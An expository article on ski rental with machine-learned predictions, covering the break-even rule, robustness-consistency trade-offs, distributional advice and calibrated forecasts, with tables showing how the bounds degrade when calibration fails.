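Research on algorithms with predictions looks for rules that do well when a prediction is right and limit the loss when it is wrong. The standard example is ski rental, in which a skier can rent for 1 a day or buy for b without knowing how long the season will last. The same problem arises when running a solver costs 1 per second, like renting, and a fallback that always settles the matter, such as paying an expert, costs b, like buying.

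If the runtime x were known in advance, the best choice would take the smaller of x and b seconds. Without a forecast, a program can follow the break-even rule, which runs the solver for b seconds and then uses the fallback if the solver hasn't finished. This never takes more than twice the minimum time.

A program that trusts a forecast completely would use the fallback at once if the predicted runtime is at least b, and otherwise run the solver to the end. There is no limit on the time it can waste, since a run predicted to take ten seconds could take a year. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) adds a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The program stops the solver after λb seconds if the predicted runtime is at least b, and after b/λ seconds otherwise.

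In the first case, the worst outcome is that the program stops the solver just before it would have finished. The program then spends λb + b when it could have spent λb, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ. In the second case, it spends at most b/λ + b when it could have spent b, which gives the same ratio. If the forecast is on the correct side of b, the program spends at most λb + b instead of b in the first case and the minimum in the second. The ratio is then at most 1 + λ.

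| λ | Cost ratio if the forecast is right | Cost ratio for any forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

According to *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), Wei and Zhang proved that this trade-off is the best possible. The values in the last column hold for any instance family, but the best λ depends on how often the forecasts are wrong.

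In *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, Kim and Fan (2026) extend the idea to predicted distributions. Their program computes the best stopping time under the forecast, then moves it into the range from λb to b/λ if it falls outside. The cost ratio again stays below about 1 + 1/λ however far the true distribution has shifted. In one of their examples, half the cases last 2b/3 and half last 2b. With λ = 1/3, the program's average cost is 1.17b, compared with 1.33b for a rule that uses a single predicted number.

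Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, instead add √b to the predicted best stopping time and ignore the last 1/√b of the predicted tail. If b is 10,000, they add 100 seconds and ignore the last 1%. Their bound on the extra time grows with √b times the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, which is the average number of seconds probability must be moved to turn one into the other. If 1% of runs take 10,000 seconds longer than predicted, the distance is 100 and the bound is of order 10,000, no better than using the fallback immediately. A small error in the tail can therefore make the bound nearly useless, although a separate cap of order b · log b still applies.

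### Calibrated predictions, and what happens when calibration fails

Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, let the stopping time depend on the confidence of each forecast. Their model outputs a probability v that the run will last longer than b. If the model is calibrated, the program uses the break-even rule when v is 0.8 or less, and otherwise stops the solver after

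b · √((1 − v) / v)

The average cost ratio is then at most 1.8 for every value of v, and lower for very confident forecasts. At v = 0.95, the program stops after 0.23b and the bound is 1.44.

The table shows how the bound changes when the model predicts that 95% of runs on a new family will last longer than b, but the true share is different. The bound comes from the inequality Shen and colleagues use, with the true share in place of the forecast.

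| True share lasting longer than b | Bound when following the model | Bound for the break-even rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.44 | 1.95 |
| 70% | 2.47 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 3.29 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 5.36 | 1.00 |

If the true share is below about 85%, ignoring the model gives a better bound, so ten points of overconfidence are enough to cancel the benefit of using it. If the model outputs exactly 1, the program uses the fallback immediately and has no worst-case limit.

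To guard against this, Shen and colleagues include an allowance α for the largest calibration error at any forecast value. For α below 1/3, the worst-case ratio is 1 + √((1 + α)/α), which is 11 for α = 0.01 and 4.3 for α = 0.1. When α is 1/3 or more, the program always uses the break-even rule and the ratio is 2. These worst-case limits hold even if the true error is larger than α, but the bound on the average does not. A larger allowance also weakens the average bound. At v = 0.95, an allowance of 0.1 raises it from 1.44 to 1.99, almost the worst-case ratio of 2 without any prediction. The language models that Fan and colleagues trained on mathematics had an average calibration error of 0.23 on code, so an allowance of 0.1 could easily be too small after a shift.

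Intervals have a similar weakness. *Signal-Aware Workload Shifting Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictors* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds only while the true values lie inside the stated intervals. Intervals can also be too wide to help. If 30% of runs take more than 2b and the rest less than b/2, a 90% interval has to include runs from both groups. In that case, the interval-based method that Shen and colleagues examine uses the break-even rule.

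Shen and colleagues tested their rule on bicycle rentals in New York, where a rider can pay by the minute or buy a day pass. The rule often had the lowest average cost ratio of the methods compared. The tests did not measure cost under distribution shift.

Shen and colleagues' second application, job scheduling, depends less on exact probabilities. A program has to process urgent jobs first but has only a predicted probability that each job is urgent. The order depends on how the probabilities rank the jobs, and Shen and colleagues extend their result to miscalibrated models whose higher forecasts never correspond to lower true frequencies. But the program also uses a fixed probability threshold to decide whether to set aside a job that turns out not to be urgent, so a shift that preserves the ranking can still make that decision wrong.
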